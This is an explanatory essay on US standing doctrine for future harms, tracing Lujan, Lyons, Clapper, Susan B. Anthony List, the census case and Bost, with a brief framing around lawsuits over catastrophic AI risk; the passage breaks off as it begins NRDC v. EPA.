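# Risk of Future Harm and Standing to Sue in US Courts

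## What a plaintiff must show to sue in federal court

In US law, standing is a plaintiff's entitlement to have a court decide a dispute. Federal judges decide whether a plaintiff has standing before they consider who is right, and they dismiss the case if the plaintiff lacks it, however strong the case is otherwise. Most plaintiffs can show standing easily because they have already been harmed, as when a truck breaks a driver's leg. It is harder to show when the harm has not happened yet. Customers have sued because thieves copied their data and might use it, and coastal states have sued because the sea is rising. In the 2020s a few plaintiffs began to sue over catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. A lawsuit after such an event would do little good, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can sue beforehand.

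Article III of the Constitution gives the federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies" but defines neither, and the Supreme Court derives the standing requirement from those words. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), noted that in ordinary speech a police inquiry can be a "case" and a quarrel in Congress a "controversy", so judges have to work out which disputes belong in court. Federal courts still use the three requirements listed in his opinion. The plaintiff must have an injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete, particularized, and actual or imminent. The injury must be traceable to the defendant's conduct and not to the independent choice of someone outside the case. It must also be redressable, meaning that the order the plaintiff wants would probably prevent or repair it. The Supreme Court observed in *Food and Drug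 Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that traceability and redressability are usually either both met or both unmet, because if the defendant is causing the harm, stopping the defendant or making it pay will normally help.

### The crocodile and the elephant

*Lujan* concerned the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior to make sure that their projects do not jeopardize a listed species. In 1978 the government interpreted this duty to cover projects abroad, but in 1986 it limited the duty to the United States and the high seas. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, sued to restore the earlier rule. A group can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, and Defenders argued that two of its members could have.

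Joyce Kelly visited Egypt in 1986 and saw the habitat of the Nile crocodile. She intended to return and hoped to see the animal itself, and she objected to the American role in work on the Aswan High Dam. Amy Skilbred went to Sri Lanka in 1981 but saw no elephants, and she hoped to see some before an American-funded development project ruined their habitat. When a lawyer asked her under oath when she would return, she mentioned the civil war and said, "Not next year, I will say."

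The majority held that the women lacked standing because intentions to return "some day", without plans, did not make an injury imminent. It accepted that the law protects an interest in watching animals, and it assumed for argument's sake that the projects threatened the animals. Scalia conceded that imminence is "a somewhat elastic concept" but thought the plaintiffs had stretched it too far, since their injury lay at no particular time and would happen only if they chose to travel. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined this part of the opinion, admitted that asking for airline tickets may seem trivial, but he still required something similar because neither woman used the sites regularly.

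Justice John Paul Stevens voted against Defenders on another ground but thought the two women had standing. In his view, a person who studies a species is injured when someone harms the species, so a court should judge imminence by how likely that harm is and how soon it would occur, not by the date of the person's next trip. Which event a court uses to judge imminence matters a good deal to anyone suing over a risk.

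Four justices also found that a win would not have helped the plaintiffs. The agencies paying for the projects were not parties to the case and denied that the Secretary's rule bound them. The American aid agency supplied less than a tenth of the money for the Sri Lankan project, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the project would stop or do less damage without it. Plaintiffs who complain that the government has failed to regulate somebody else often face this problem, because their injury depends on what third parties do next. The Court in *Lujan* called standing in such cases "substantially more difficult" to establish.

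### What the words mean

A concrete injury is real rather than abstract, such as a hospital bill. Since 2021 the Supreme Court has judged less tangible harms by how closely they resemble harms that courts have traditionally recognized. The line is hard to draw. In August 2026, a 5–4 majority in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) let the government go on building a White House ballroom. The Trust relied on one member, Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who expected to visit the neighborhood about once a month and said the building's bulk would spoil what she came to see. The majority classed this as distaste, which is not a concrete and particularized injury, and held that the Trust probably lacked standing. Chief Justice John Roberts replied in dissent that a plaintiff who wants to look at a crocodile can now get into court but one who wants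 to look at the White House cannot. Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) agrees with Roberts about what *Lujan* requires. Both seem right on that narrow point, since Hoagland had the regular visits that Kelly and Skilbred lacked.

A "particularized" injury is one that the plaintiff suffers personally. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), a congressman challenged the counting of mail ballots that arrive after election day. The Supreme Court held that a candidate, who has spent time and money seeking the office, has an interest in a lawful count that differs in kind from the interest every voter has in an accurate one.

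An injury is "imminent" if it is likely to occur soon. Skilbred's loss would have been imminent if she had held a ticket to Sri Lanka for the following month and bulldozers had been due at the elephants' habitat the week before her trip. The Court has sometimes used a stricter phrase, requiring that the injury be "certainly impending".

A generalized grievance is a complaint about government or social conduct that the plaintiff shares with everyone, and federal courts will not hear it. The standard example is a suit by a taxpayer who objected that the government would not publish the Central Intelligence Agency's spending, although the Constitution calls for a regular account of public money. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit in 1974 because, even if he was right about the Constitution, the secrecy affected him no differently from the rest of the public.

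A harm can count as an injury even if everybody suffers it. Scalia distinguished mass fraud and mass torts from generalized grievances, and Kennedy wrote that the number of people injured does not matter so long as the plaintiff is one of them. If a factory poisons a city's water, each person who falls ill has a personal injury. The taxpayer, by contrast, had only an interest in seeing the law obeyed. On that reasoning, a disaster that killed everyone would injure each victim as personally as a car crash does, though a court would still have to find the disaster imminent.

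Congress can make it easier to sue, but it cannot remove the requirement that plaintiffs have a personal stake in the case. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue over a violation, but in *Lujan* the Supreme Court reversed the lower court and held that a statute cannot turn the public's interest in lawful government into a private right for people who have suffered no injury. The Court explained that someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam, unlike someone at the other end of the country, can sue if the licensing agency skips a legally required environmental study. She can do so even if she cannot show that the study would change the decision and the dam is many years from completion. Justice Kennedy, concurring, added that Congress may define new injuries and chains of causation that courts would not otherwise recognize, provided it identifies the injury and ties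 it to the people who may sue.

### Proof, and what a dismissal decides

Standing is separate from the merits, the question of who is right. In the ballroom case, the majority expressly declined to rule on whether the project was legal, while the four dissenters thought it was probably illegal because Congress had not authorized it. These positions are compatible. A dismissal for lack of standing is not a finding that the defendant acted lawfully or that the danger the plaintiff described is imaginary.

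The plaintiff has the burden of establishing each element, and that burden grows as the case proceeds. At the pleading stage, a defendant who moves to dismiss must argue as if the facts alleged in the complaint were true, and general allegations of injury may be enough. A complaint that describes only possibilities can still fail. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a complaint about what AI "could" or "may" do to the state. At summary judgment, when one side asks the judge to decide without a trial, the plaintiff must produce sworn statements or other evidence of specific facts. Kelly and Skilbred failed at this stage, though their vague plans might well have been enough at the pleading stage. At trial, the plaintiff must prove whatever the defendant disputes.

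### Adolph Lyons and the second chokehold

At about 2 a.m. on October 6, 1976, Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons, a 24-year-old Black man, for a burned-out tail-light. According to the evidence, which was uncontradicted at that point, he obeyed the officers, complained that his keys were hurting his hand, and within seconds had an officer's forearm across his throat. He blacked out and woke on the ground, spitting blood and dirt. The officers gave him a traffic citation and let him go.

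Lyons sued the officers and the city for damages, meaning money for what had happened. He also sought an injunction, a court order barring chokeholds unless the person being restrained seemed about to use deadly force. The lower courts granted a preliminary injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four.

Justice Byron White saw no difficulty with Lyons's claim for damages, because that injury had already occurred. But an injunction protects against future injury, so Lyons had to show a "real and immediate" threat that the police would choke him again. For that to happen, he would have to meet the police again, and either an officer would have to choke him without provocation or Lyons would have to provoke it by resisting. White wrote that to establish a real enough threat, Lyons would have had to allege that he would have another encounter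 and also either that all Los Angeles officers always choke everyone they deal with or that the city ordered or authorized them to do so. Without such allegations, he had no better claim to an injunction than any other resident. Emotional distress can increase damages, but in deciding whether Lyons could seek an injunction, the Court considered the reality of the threat, not his fear of it.

White never put a number on the threat, but Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent reports at least 975 chokeholds between February 1975 and July 1980, and at least 16 deaths after chokeholds since 1975, twelve of them of Black men. Spread evenly over a city of about three million people, 975 chokeholds give a crude estimate of roughly one chance in 17,000 per resident per year. That is surely too low for a young Black man who drives at night, and too high for an unprovoked chokehold, since the count includes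 people who resisted. Still, the estimate suggests why the two sides could read the same record differently. The risk to Lyons personally was small, even though the police were almost certain to choke someone.

Marshall objected that nobody can show that he in particular will be the next victim, so nobody can get an order against the chokehold policy, and the city may keep it for as long as it is willing to pay for the injuries and deaths. White answered that the damages suit would test whether the chokehold was legal, and that state courts, which need not adopt the federal rules on standing, remain free to grant injunctions that federal courts must refuse. His first point is sound but limited, because damages paid after an injury do not prevent it, and they are no use if the injury leaves nobody alive to collect them.

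*Lyons* established that a plaintiff needs standing separately for each form of relief. Marshall thought this rule was new, since earlier cases had asked only whether the plaintiff had a personal stake in the dispute. Courts now apply it routinely, and they divide claims in other ways too. In *Trump v. California* (2026), the Supreme Court majority assessed the states' standing to challenge an executive order on elections separately for each section of the order. *Lyons* itself is still in use, and *Lyons, Remedies, and the Fourth Amendment in Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (Brett, 2026) recounts that Justice Brett Kavanaugh relied on it when the Court suspended an injunction against immigration stops without reasonable suspicion around Los Angeles.

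### Why the Court insists on an injury

The Court bases the standing requirement mainly on the separation of powers. The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and Scalia argued in *Lujan* that if any citizen could sue over any violation, judges would take over that job. In *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the Court quoted Scalia's version of the question a plaintiff must answer first, "What's it to you?", and accepted that this requirement may keep some legal questions out of federal court. It left those questions to elections and legislatures.

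The Court also requires standing because it wants to decide real disputes. It has refused to give advice on abstract points of law since 1793, when it turned down a request from George Washington. The argument is that people with something to lose will bring out the facts a judge needs, and that waiting for them to sue lets those most directly affected decide whether to fight. This second reason is a weaker justification for the standing requirement than the first, since Defenders of Wildlife litigated for years and would hardly have argued better if Skilbred had bought a plane ticket.

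Critics reply that the injury requirement is a modern invention. The Supreme Court seems to have first described standing as an Article III limit in 1944, and the phrase "injury in fact" entered its case law only in 1970. A recent law-review note, *The Evolution of Standing and the Need for Foundational Realism* (2025), argues that the three-part test lacks firm constitutional grounding and that the Court has made it look older than it is by citing precedent selectively. Nelson and Woolhandler (2004), in *Does History Defeat Standing Doctrine?*, defend the doctrine, arguing that the idea of standing is not new and that treating it as constitutional contradicts no settled historical consensus. They do not claim that history requires the modern version, and they concede that *qui tam* actions, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the proceeds, may be enough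 to refute such a claim. The Court was also dismissing generalized grievances before it adopted the modern vocabulary. In 1922 it dismissed a citizen's challenge to the way the states had ratified the Nineteenth Amendment because the challenge was not a "case" under Article III. The critics therefore have a stronger argument against the details of the test than against the existence of some limit, and those details decide suits over future harm.

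### Present risk, future harm

A plaintiff who faces a risk of future harm can describe her injury in two ways. She can say the injury is the harm itself, such as a flood or a chokehold. That harm is clearly concrete, but she must show that it is imminent, which Lyons could not do. Or she can say the injury is her present exposure to a danger the defendant created. She then need not predict that the harm will occur, but she must show that the risk alone is concrete. Since 2021, the Supreme Court has held that in suits for damages such a risk generally is not concrete.

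A plaintiff also cannot easily solve this problem by pointing to the burdens that the risk already imposes on her. In *Trump v. California*, the states said they had to start planning immediately for the federal citizenship lists that the executive order told officials to compile. The majority answered that plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money to prepare for a harm that may never happen. Justice Stevens's approach in *Lujan* would have made standing easier to establish, because he focused on the act that causes the damage rather than the later moment when the plaintiff feels the loss, but no other justice joined his opinion.

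## Clapper v. Amnesty International and the test for future injury

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the plaintiffs made both arguments available to people who face a risk of future harm. They argued that the government would probably intercept their international calls and that they were already spending money to guard against this. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments, five to four. Judges now take much of their vocabulary for future injury from the Court's opinion and one of its footnotes.

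### The 2008 surveillance law

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a special court to approve wiretaps for intelligence purposes. The government had to show probable cause that its target was a foreign power or the agent of one, and that the target was using the line or facility to be tapped. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept calls and emails without a warrant when one party was abroad and seemed to belong to al Qaeda or an allied group. The special court took over supervision of such surveillance in January 2007. One of its judges then narrowed what the court allowed, and the administration asked Congress for broader authority.

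The FISA Amendments Act of 2008 added Section 702, which lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorize surveillance of foreigners abroad for up to a year at a time. They need not show that a target is a foreign power or the agent of one, or identify the facilities they will tap. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews their general procedures instead of each target. They may not target Americans, but they can intercept calls between Americans and a foreign target.

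The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists, researchers and organizations whose work involved such calls. Scott McKay represented Sami Omar Al-Hussayen, who was acquitted of terrorism charges in 2004, and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay. McKay swore that before 2008 the government had intercepted some 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails involving Al-Hussayen. Sylvia Royce represented another Guantánamo prisoner and took calls from his brother, a student in Germany. Joanne Mariner, a human rights researcher, regularly phoned and emailed former detainees and their relatives in places such as Jordan, Pakistan and Gaza to trace people whom the Central Intelligence Agency had sent to countries that tortured them.

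The plaintiffs sued on the day the Act became law, before anyone outside the government could know how officials would use it. They wanted a declaration that section 702 was unconstitutional and an injunction against surveillance under it. The trial judge held that they lacked standing. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, disagreed. It found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept the plaintiffs' communications at some point, and it held that the costs they had incurred out of reasonable fear were a present injury. Its judges then split evenly on whether to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear it.

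### Five links

Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Second Circuit had used the wrong test. A threatened injury must be "certainly impending", a phrase he drew from earlier cases, and a possible future injury is not enough. He then listed what would have to happen before the plaintiffs suffered the harm they feared:

1. The government decides to target the foreigners with whom the plaintiffs communicate.
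2. It uses section 702 to do so and not some other method of surveillance.
3. The judges of the special court find that the government's procedures comply with the statute and with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.
4. The government succeeds in intercepting the foreigners' communications.
5. The plaintiffs are parties to the particular communications that the government intercepts.

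A chain of events like this becomes less likely with each added step. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% a step, it is 59%. For the whole sequence to be more likely than not, each step needs a chance of about 87%.

The arithmetic fits these facts badly, however. The steps were not independent, because a government intent on hearing a prisoner's family will also choose the most convenient legal authority and write procedures that the court will approve. The chain also describes a single interception, whereas the plaintiffs made many calls and interception of any one would have been enough. If each call had an independent 1% chance of interception, the chance of at least one interception over 200 calls would be about 87%.

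Alito did not attempt any such calculation, and he was probably not estimating a probability at all. Much of the opinion reads as a refusal to guess what officials will do. Section 702 authorized the surveillance but did not order it, so in his view the plaintiffs could "only speculate" about how two officials would use their discretion. On the special court's approval, he quoted *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), in which the Court had said that a litigant cannot prove in advance how the judicial system will decide his case. This would be a strange statement about odds, because in 2011 the special court approved 1,674 of the 1,676 applications before it, 30 of them with some modification, and the government withdrew the other two.

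The plaintiffs also failed to show traceability. Alito wrote that even if they could prove that an interception was imminent, they would still have to show that it would happen under section 702. The government could still use the older parts of the 1978 Act or get information from foreign intelligence services, and the plaintiffs had not challenged either. A higher probability of being overheard would not have solved this problem.

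He also wrote that the Court's inquiry into standing is "especially rigorous" when a plaintiff asks it to hold that Congress or the President acted unconstitutionally, and that the Court had often found no standing in cases about intelligence and foreign affairs. A lawsuit's subject matters a good deal to judges who are wary of supervising intelligence agencies, even though it should not affect a forecast of injury. *Clapper* is therefore better read as a decision about what counts as evidence of other people's choices than as a finding that the interception was improbable. When a court refuses to guess at those choices, a plaintiff has to show that the people making them behave predictably, and merely multiplying better probability estimates will not be enough.

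The plaintiffs could hardly prove that the government was intercepting their communications, since it keeps its targets secret. At oral argument, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was doing so. Alito called this suggestion "puzzling". He wrote that the burden of proof was the plaintiffs', and that the procedure would let a terrorist find out whether he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit and seeing whether the court dismissed it.

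The plaintiffs warned that if they could not sue, nobody could. Alito replied that this would not be a reason to find standing even if it were true, and that it was not true. The special court reviewed the government's procedures, and a communications company could contest an order to assist. If the government meant to use the resulting evidence against someone in court, it had to notify that person, who could then challenge the surveillance.

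### Footnote 5

Halfway through the opinion, Alito qualified the strict test. He wrote in footnote 5 that the Court's cases "do not uniformly require" proof that a harm is "literally certain" to come about. In some of them, the Court had found standing on the basis of a "substantial risk" of harm, which may prompt a plaintiff to "reasonably incur costs" to reduce or avoid it. He did not say when the looser wording applied or whether it really differed from the stricter one. To the extent that it did, he wrote, the plaintiffs failed that test as well, because reaching their injury took too many inferences. (He also misquoted his own standard in the footnote, calling it "clearly impending".)

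The Court added in the footnote that a plaintiff must plead and prove concrete facts showing that the defendant's conduct created the substantial risk, and cannot rely on speculation about the choices of people who are not before the court. The looser wording therefore lowers the probability of harm that a plaintiff must show, but does not relax the requirement for evidence about third parties.

The SCOTUSblog commentary *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* (2014) describes the footnote as an apparent concession to the dissent and, in effect, a second ground for the decision. It says that people who followed the case law before 2013 had assumed a substantial risk of harm was enough for standing. After *Clapper*, they could not tell whether the Court had replaced that standard or had only found that these plaintiffs failed to meet it.

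### Spending money on precautions

The plaintiffs also argued that the precautions they had already taken against surveillance were injuries. Some had stopped discussing certain subjects by phone or email, or spoke "in generalities rather than specifics". They said the threat of surveillance compelled them to travel to talk in person. The Second Circuit had accepted these burdens as injuries so long as the fear behind them was not "fanciful, paranoid, or otherwise unreasonable".

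Alito held that plaintiffs "cannot manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. Otherwise, a plaintiff whose feared injury was too uncertain to support a lawsuit could gain standing "for the price of a plane ticket", as a dissenting judge on the Second Circuit had put it. Alito also relied on *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the Court had rejected a challenge by people who said that the mere existence of an Army intelligence program inhibited their speech.

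A plane ticket would have helped the plaintiffs in *Lujan*, the endangered-species case, where Justice Kennedy wanted to see one. A ticket to Sri Lanka would have made Amy Skilbred's injury more likely, because it would have taken her to the place where she expected the harm to occur. In *Clapper*, a lawyer's ticket to meet a client in person made interception less likely and showed only that the lawyer was worried about it.

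The plaintiffs' evidence of their burdens was weaker than their description suggests. They cited only one trip, which was to New York City to meet other lawyers. It was also unclear whether the 2008 law had caused their precautions, since the interceptions that McKay reported took place under the earlier law and had already given him reason to be careful. The Court could have rejected much of the evidence on costs for these reasons alone, but it stated the rule in general terms. Federal courts have since applied it well beyond surveillance, including to customers who buy credit monitoring after a data breach and organizations that divert resources to oppose a policy.

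The need to take precautions against a future harm can sometimes support standing. Three years before *Clapper*, Alito had written the Supreme Court's opinion in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which farmers who grew conventional alfalfa objected to a federal agency's decision to deregulate a genetically engineered variety. They feared that bees would carry pollen from their neighbors' engineered plants to their own crops. To guard against this, they would have to test for contamination and take steps to secure a supply of unmodified seed. The Court held that they would suffer these harms even if the engineered gene never reached their fields, and that the harms were concrete enough for standing. The farmers still lost on the remedy, and SCOTUSblog's *Monsanto Company v. Geertson Seed Farms* records that the Court voted 7–1 to reverse the trial judge's ban on planting the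 engineered crop.

Alito distinguished the farmers from the *Clapper* plaintiffs by their evidence. The farmers had shown that growers were already planting engineered seed in all the major areas of alfalfa seed production, that bees range at least two to ten miles, and that the farms lay well within that distance of one another. He wrote that the *Clapper* plaintiffs had only conjecture about what the government might do.

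Justice Alito's distinction between *Monsanto* and *Clapper* is valid but limited. Once the engineered crop is planted, contamination depends on insects, and a biologist can testify about how far bees fly. But the farmers could also inspect their neighbors' fields, while the plaintiffs in *Clapper* could not inspect the NSA. The two groups may have faced equally large risks but had very different chances of documenting them. Justice Stephen Breyer also wrote in dissent that the Court in *Monsanto* had expressed no view on how probable contamination was and had found standing based on the farmers' precautions. If he was right, *Monsanto* is harder to reconcile with *Clapper* than Alito acknowledged.

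### Breyer's dissent

Breyer, writing for four justices, argued that the Supreme Court had never made certainty the test. Sometimes it had described a "certainly impending" injury as sufficient for standing, but not as necessary. In a 1923 case, for example, it wrote that if the injury is certainly impending, "that is enough". At other times the phrase concerned when an injury would happen. On Breyer's reading, the problem in *Lujan* was that "some day" might mean any time in the plaintiffs' lives, and in another case a senator's injury was too remote because it could not affect him until he next ran for office. He thought that "certainly" merely emphasized "impending". He also said he had examined quite a few standing cases and found none that used the phrase to deny standing to a plaintiff whose injury was as likely as this one.

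Justice Breyer's dissent cited several decisions in which the Court had accepted much less than certainty. In *Pennell v. City of San Jose* (1988), landlords could challenge a limit on rent increases although they had not shown that they would raise rents enough to cause hardship, that any tenant would object, or that the city's hearing officers would rule against them. Their injury, like the one claimed in *Clapper*, depended on a chain of independent choices, and the last was a decision by officials. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), nursing-home residents could challenge a rule that allowed their transfer to less desirable homes, although a court order had blocked some of the transfers and the nursing home itself had not threatened any.

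Breyer made the same point with examples from ordinary private lawsuits. He asked whether a court would turn homeowners away if unlawful dam-building created a high risk of flooding, but the risk was 60 percent rather than 90. If a seller who had promised wheat to an American buyer threatened to load it onto a ship bound for India, the buyer could sue at once, even though the seller might relent or the ship might turn around. Breyer concluded that the Constitution requires something closer to a "reasonable probability" or "high probability".

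Justice Breyer thought that the plaintiffs easily met that standard. They discussed terrorism and detention with the relatives and associates of suspects. The government had a strong motive to listen to such conversations, had done so before, and had the equipment. Breyer cited a newspaper report that the NSA's systems intercepted and stored 1.7 billion emails, calls and other communications every day. The government had not described any special circumstance that would prevent an interception, though he acknowledged that one could always be imagined, just as one could imagine a chemical keeping a street dry in pouring rain. He wrote that a judge had only to assume that the government was doing its job to find a high probability of interception.

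Breyer also addressed which surveillance method the government would use. Many of the plaintiffs' contacts, such as a prisoner's brother or a witness, were neither foreign powers nor agents of foreign powers, so the government could target them under section 702 but not under the older provisions. This is probably his best point, because it replaces speculation about officials' preferences with a reading of the statutes. It does not rule out the other possibilities Alito mentioned, foreign intelligence services and surveillance outside the 1978 Act. McKay's 30,000 intercepted communications are good evidence that the government wanted to hear his client and could do so, but equally good evidence that it did not need section 702.

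### The disclosures of 2013

Just over three months after the decision, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* began to publish classified documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. The documents described a program called PRISM, through which the agency used section 702 to obtain emails and other messages from large American internet companies, and "upstream" collection from the cables and switches that carry internet traffic. According to a 2011 opinion of the special court, which the government declassified in August 2013, the agency was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under section 702. The intelligence agencies later reported that they targeted about 89,000 people, groups or entities under section 702 during 2013, all under a single court order.

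The documents left no serious doubt that the government used section 702 on a large scale, that the special court approved its procedures, and that the government could intercept the communications it wanted. Three of the five links in Alito's chain were now matters of record. The other two still depended on inference, because the documents did not establish that the government had targeted the contacts of McKay, Royce or Mariner, or had collected a particular call of theirs. But that inference was much easier to draw with tens of thousands of targets, and the evidence now supported Breyer's prediction more than the majority's doubts.

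The disclosures also led to scrutiny of Alito's assurance that criminal defendants would be able to challenge the law. Prosecutors had not been telling defendants when the evidence against them derived from section 702 surveillance. The Justice Department changed its practice and gave the first such notice in October 2013, five years after the law took effect.

### A threat of prosecution in Ohio

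The Supreme Court returned to the test for future injury in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). An Ohio law made it a crime to make certain false statements about candidates during an election campaign, punishable by up to six months in prison and a $5,000 fine. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, wanted to put up a billboard accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had supported the Affordable Care Act. His lawyer threatened legal action, and the billboard's owner refused to display the message. Driehaus then complained to the state elections commission, and a panel found, 2–1, probable cause to think the group had broken the law. Four days later, the group sued to challenge the law. Driehaus later lost the election and withdrew his complaint, but the group continued the suit because it planned to make similar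 statements about other politicians.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that a future injury may suffice if it is "certainly impending" or if there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur, citing *Clapper* and its footnote. Alito had put the "substantial risk" standard in that footnote and hedged it, but Thomas stated it in the main text as an alternative. For people who challenge a law before the state enforces it against them, Thomas applied a more specific test from earlier cases. They must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and they must face a credible threat of prosecution.

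The group met this test largely because a panel had already found probable cause against it for the same kind of statement. Anyone could file a complaint, and the commission handled about 20 to 80 a year. Thomas contrasted this with *Clapper*, where the plaintiffs had no evidence of past surveillance under the law they challenged.

SCOTUSblog points out that an actual prosecution of the group was "almost unthinkable", since the commission's proceedings very rarely led to one and the First Amendment would have been an obstacle. The likely injury was a burdensome hearing in the middle of a campaign. Thomas held that the hearing and the threat of prosecution together amounted to an injury "under the circumstances of this case", and left open whether the hearing alone would have been enough. Under the decision, a fairly small chance of the most serious harm can suffice when a lesser but more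 likely harm accompanies it. Courts may also find standing more readily when the threat is to political speech.

The Court held that a second group, the Coalition Opposed to Additional Spending and Taxes, also had standing, even though it had kept quiet to avoid proceedings against it. People whom a law directly regulates need not break it before they can challenge it. In *Clapper*, by contrast, the Court treated the harm to lawyers who avoided sensitive phone calls as self-inflicted. The Ohio law forbade the coalition's own speech and threatened it with punishment, whereas section 702 did not require or forbid the lawyers to do anything.

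### Noncitizens and the census

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the injury depended on the choices of many third parties. The Secretary of Commerce planned to ask every household about citizenship in the 2020 census. Eighteen states and several cities, counties and advocacy groups sued to stop him. They argued that noncitizen households would not respond and that the resulting undercount would cause some states to lose federal money and seats in Congress.

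After a trial, the judge predicted that the question would lead to a 5.8% undercount of noncitizen households. Several states showed that they would lose federal funds if the undercount was as little as 2%. The prediction could therefore be more than double the actual undercount and the states would still lose funds, whereas no plaintiff in *Clapper* could show a similar margin for error.

The government replied that the harm would come from third parties who broke the law by not answering the census, out of an unfounded fear that officials would misuse their answers. It cited Alito's refusal to speculate about independent actors and the Court's refusal in *Lyons*, the chokehold case, to speculate about future unlawful conduct. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the argument. Noncitizen households had responded to the census at lower rates in the past, and the Census Bureau attributed this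 at least partly to reluctance to answer a question about citizenship. The states relied on "the predictable effect of Government action on the decisions of third parties", which was enough to make the injury traceable to the Secretary.

Roberts did not need to know whether any particular family would throw the form away. A large population's behavior is often easier to forecast than one official's decision, and this forecast could be checked against earlier censuses. The states also suffered the total effect themselves, whereas Adolph Lyons could show that the police would choke people but not that he would be one of them. A plaintiff whose injury depends on other people's choices is therefore in a much stronger position if those people are numerous, have faced a similar choice before, and affect her as a group.

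### Ballots that arrive late

In *Bost*, the 2026 decision on late-arriving mail ballots, the Supreme Court almost entirely avoided making predictions. Illinois counts ballots mailed by election day if they arrive within the next two weeks. Congressman Michael Bost said that he might lose votes because of this rule and that he had to pay people to monitor the counting for longer. Five justices held that a candidate's interest in a lawful count was enough for standing, whether or not the rule hurt his chances.

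Roberts, again writing for the majority, thought that requiring plaintiffs to show a substantial risk of defeat would turn judges into "political prognosticators". He also thought it would delay many lawsuits until just before or after the election, when courts do the most damage by intervening. This reasoning is in tension with *Clapper*, where the difficulty of predicting what officials would do was a reason to deny standing. The majority in *Bost* could excuse the plaintiff from predicting what voters would do because it had identified an injury that was sure to happen, namely taking part in an election with an unlawful count, and the *Clapper* plaintiffs had no equivalent.

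The justices disagreed more sharply about whether Bost's spending gave him standing. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, would have decided the case on that ground alone. She compared Bost to the alfalfa farmers, because he was paying poll watchers to reduce a substantial risk that officials would accept defective ballots. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought he was more like the lawyers in *Clapper*. He had won his last election with 75% of the vote and had not alleged that late ballots tended to favor his opponents. She wrote that Illinois was certain to apply its rule to him, but that the harm he was spending money to prevent was speculative.

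Roberts agreed with Jackson on this point. He wrote that costs count only if the plaintiff incurs them to reduce a "substantial risk" of some independent harm, and that the risk to Bost's election was conjecture. He added that under Barrett's approach, a candidate who paid his poll watchers a penny would have standing, but one who relied on volunteers would not. This criticism is fair to any rule that treats spending as the injury, and it applies to *Monsanto* as well.

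### Which wording governs

A plaintiff who seeks to prevent a future injury now has to show a substantial risk of it. Since 2014, the Court has listed "certainly impending" and "substantial risk" as alternatives. As SCOTUSblog observes, an injury that is certainly impending always carries a substantial risk, so the stricter phrase doesn't add to what a plaintiff must prove. All three opinions in *Bost* used the looser wording. Alito, who wrote *Clapper*, joined the majority opinion, which took its rule on costs from *Clapper*'s footnote 5. Jackson called substantial risk the standard "for decades" and "not especially exacting".

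Justices still use the older phrase. In *Bost*, Barrett defined an imminent injury as one that is "certainly impending" rather than "speculative", but said on the same page that a plaintiff may establish standing through the costs of guarding against a substantial risk. Jackson quoted the stricter phrase when she explained why Bost's spending did not give him standing. Neither seems to have thought that the choice of words affected the outcome, and the disputes in *Clapper* and *Bost* depended mostly on whether the plaintiffs had supplied enough facts.

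The Court has not said how large a risk must be to count as substantial. In the census case, the trial judge expected an undercount almost three times the size needed to injure the states, and in the Ohio case a panel had already ruled against the campaigners once. So neither the states nor the campaigners had to argue that a small chance of a very grave harm was enough for standing.

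## NRDC v. EPA and standing based on a small, measured risk

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had to base its standing on a very small risk of harm, but unlike most plaintiffs it could quantify that risk. In March 2006, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal regulations, held that NRDC lacked standing. In August, the same judges withdrew that opinion and held that NRDC had standing, although the forecast of harm had hardly changed.

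The case concerned methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. It also thins the ozone layer, letting through more ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, developed countries agreed to stop producing methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the member countries approve. For 2005, the member countries let the United States produce or import 7,659 metric tons. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorized the full amount, and NRDC objected that American users should have drawn down existing stocks first.

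### Ten deaths in 145 years

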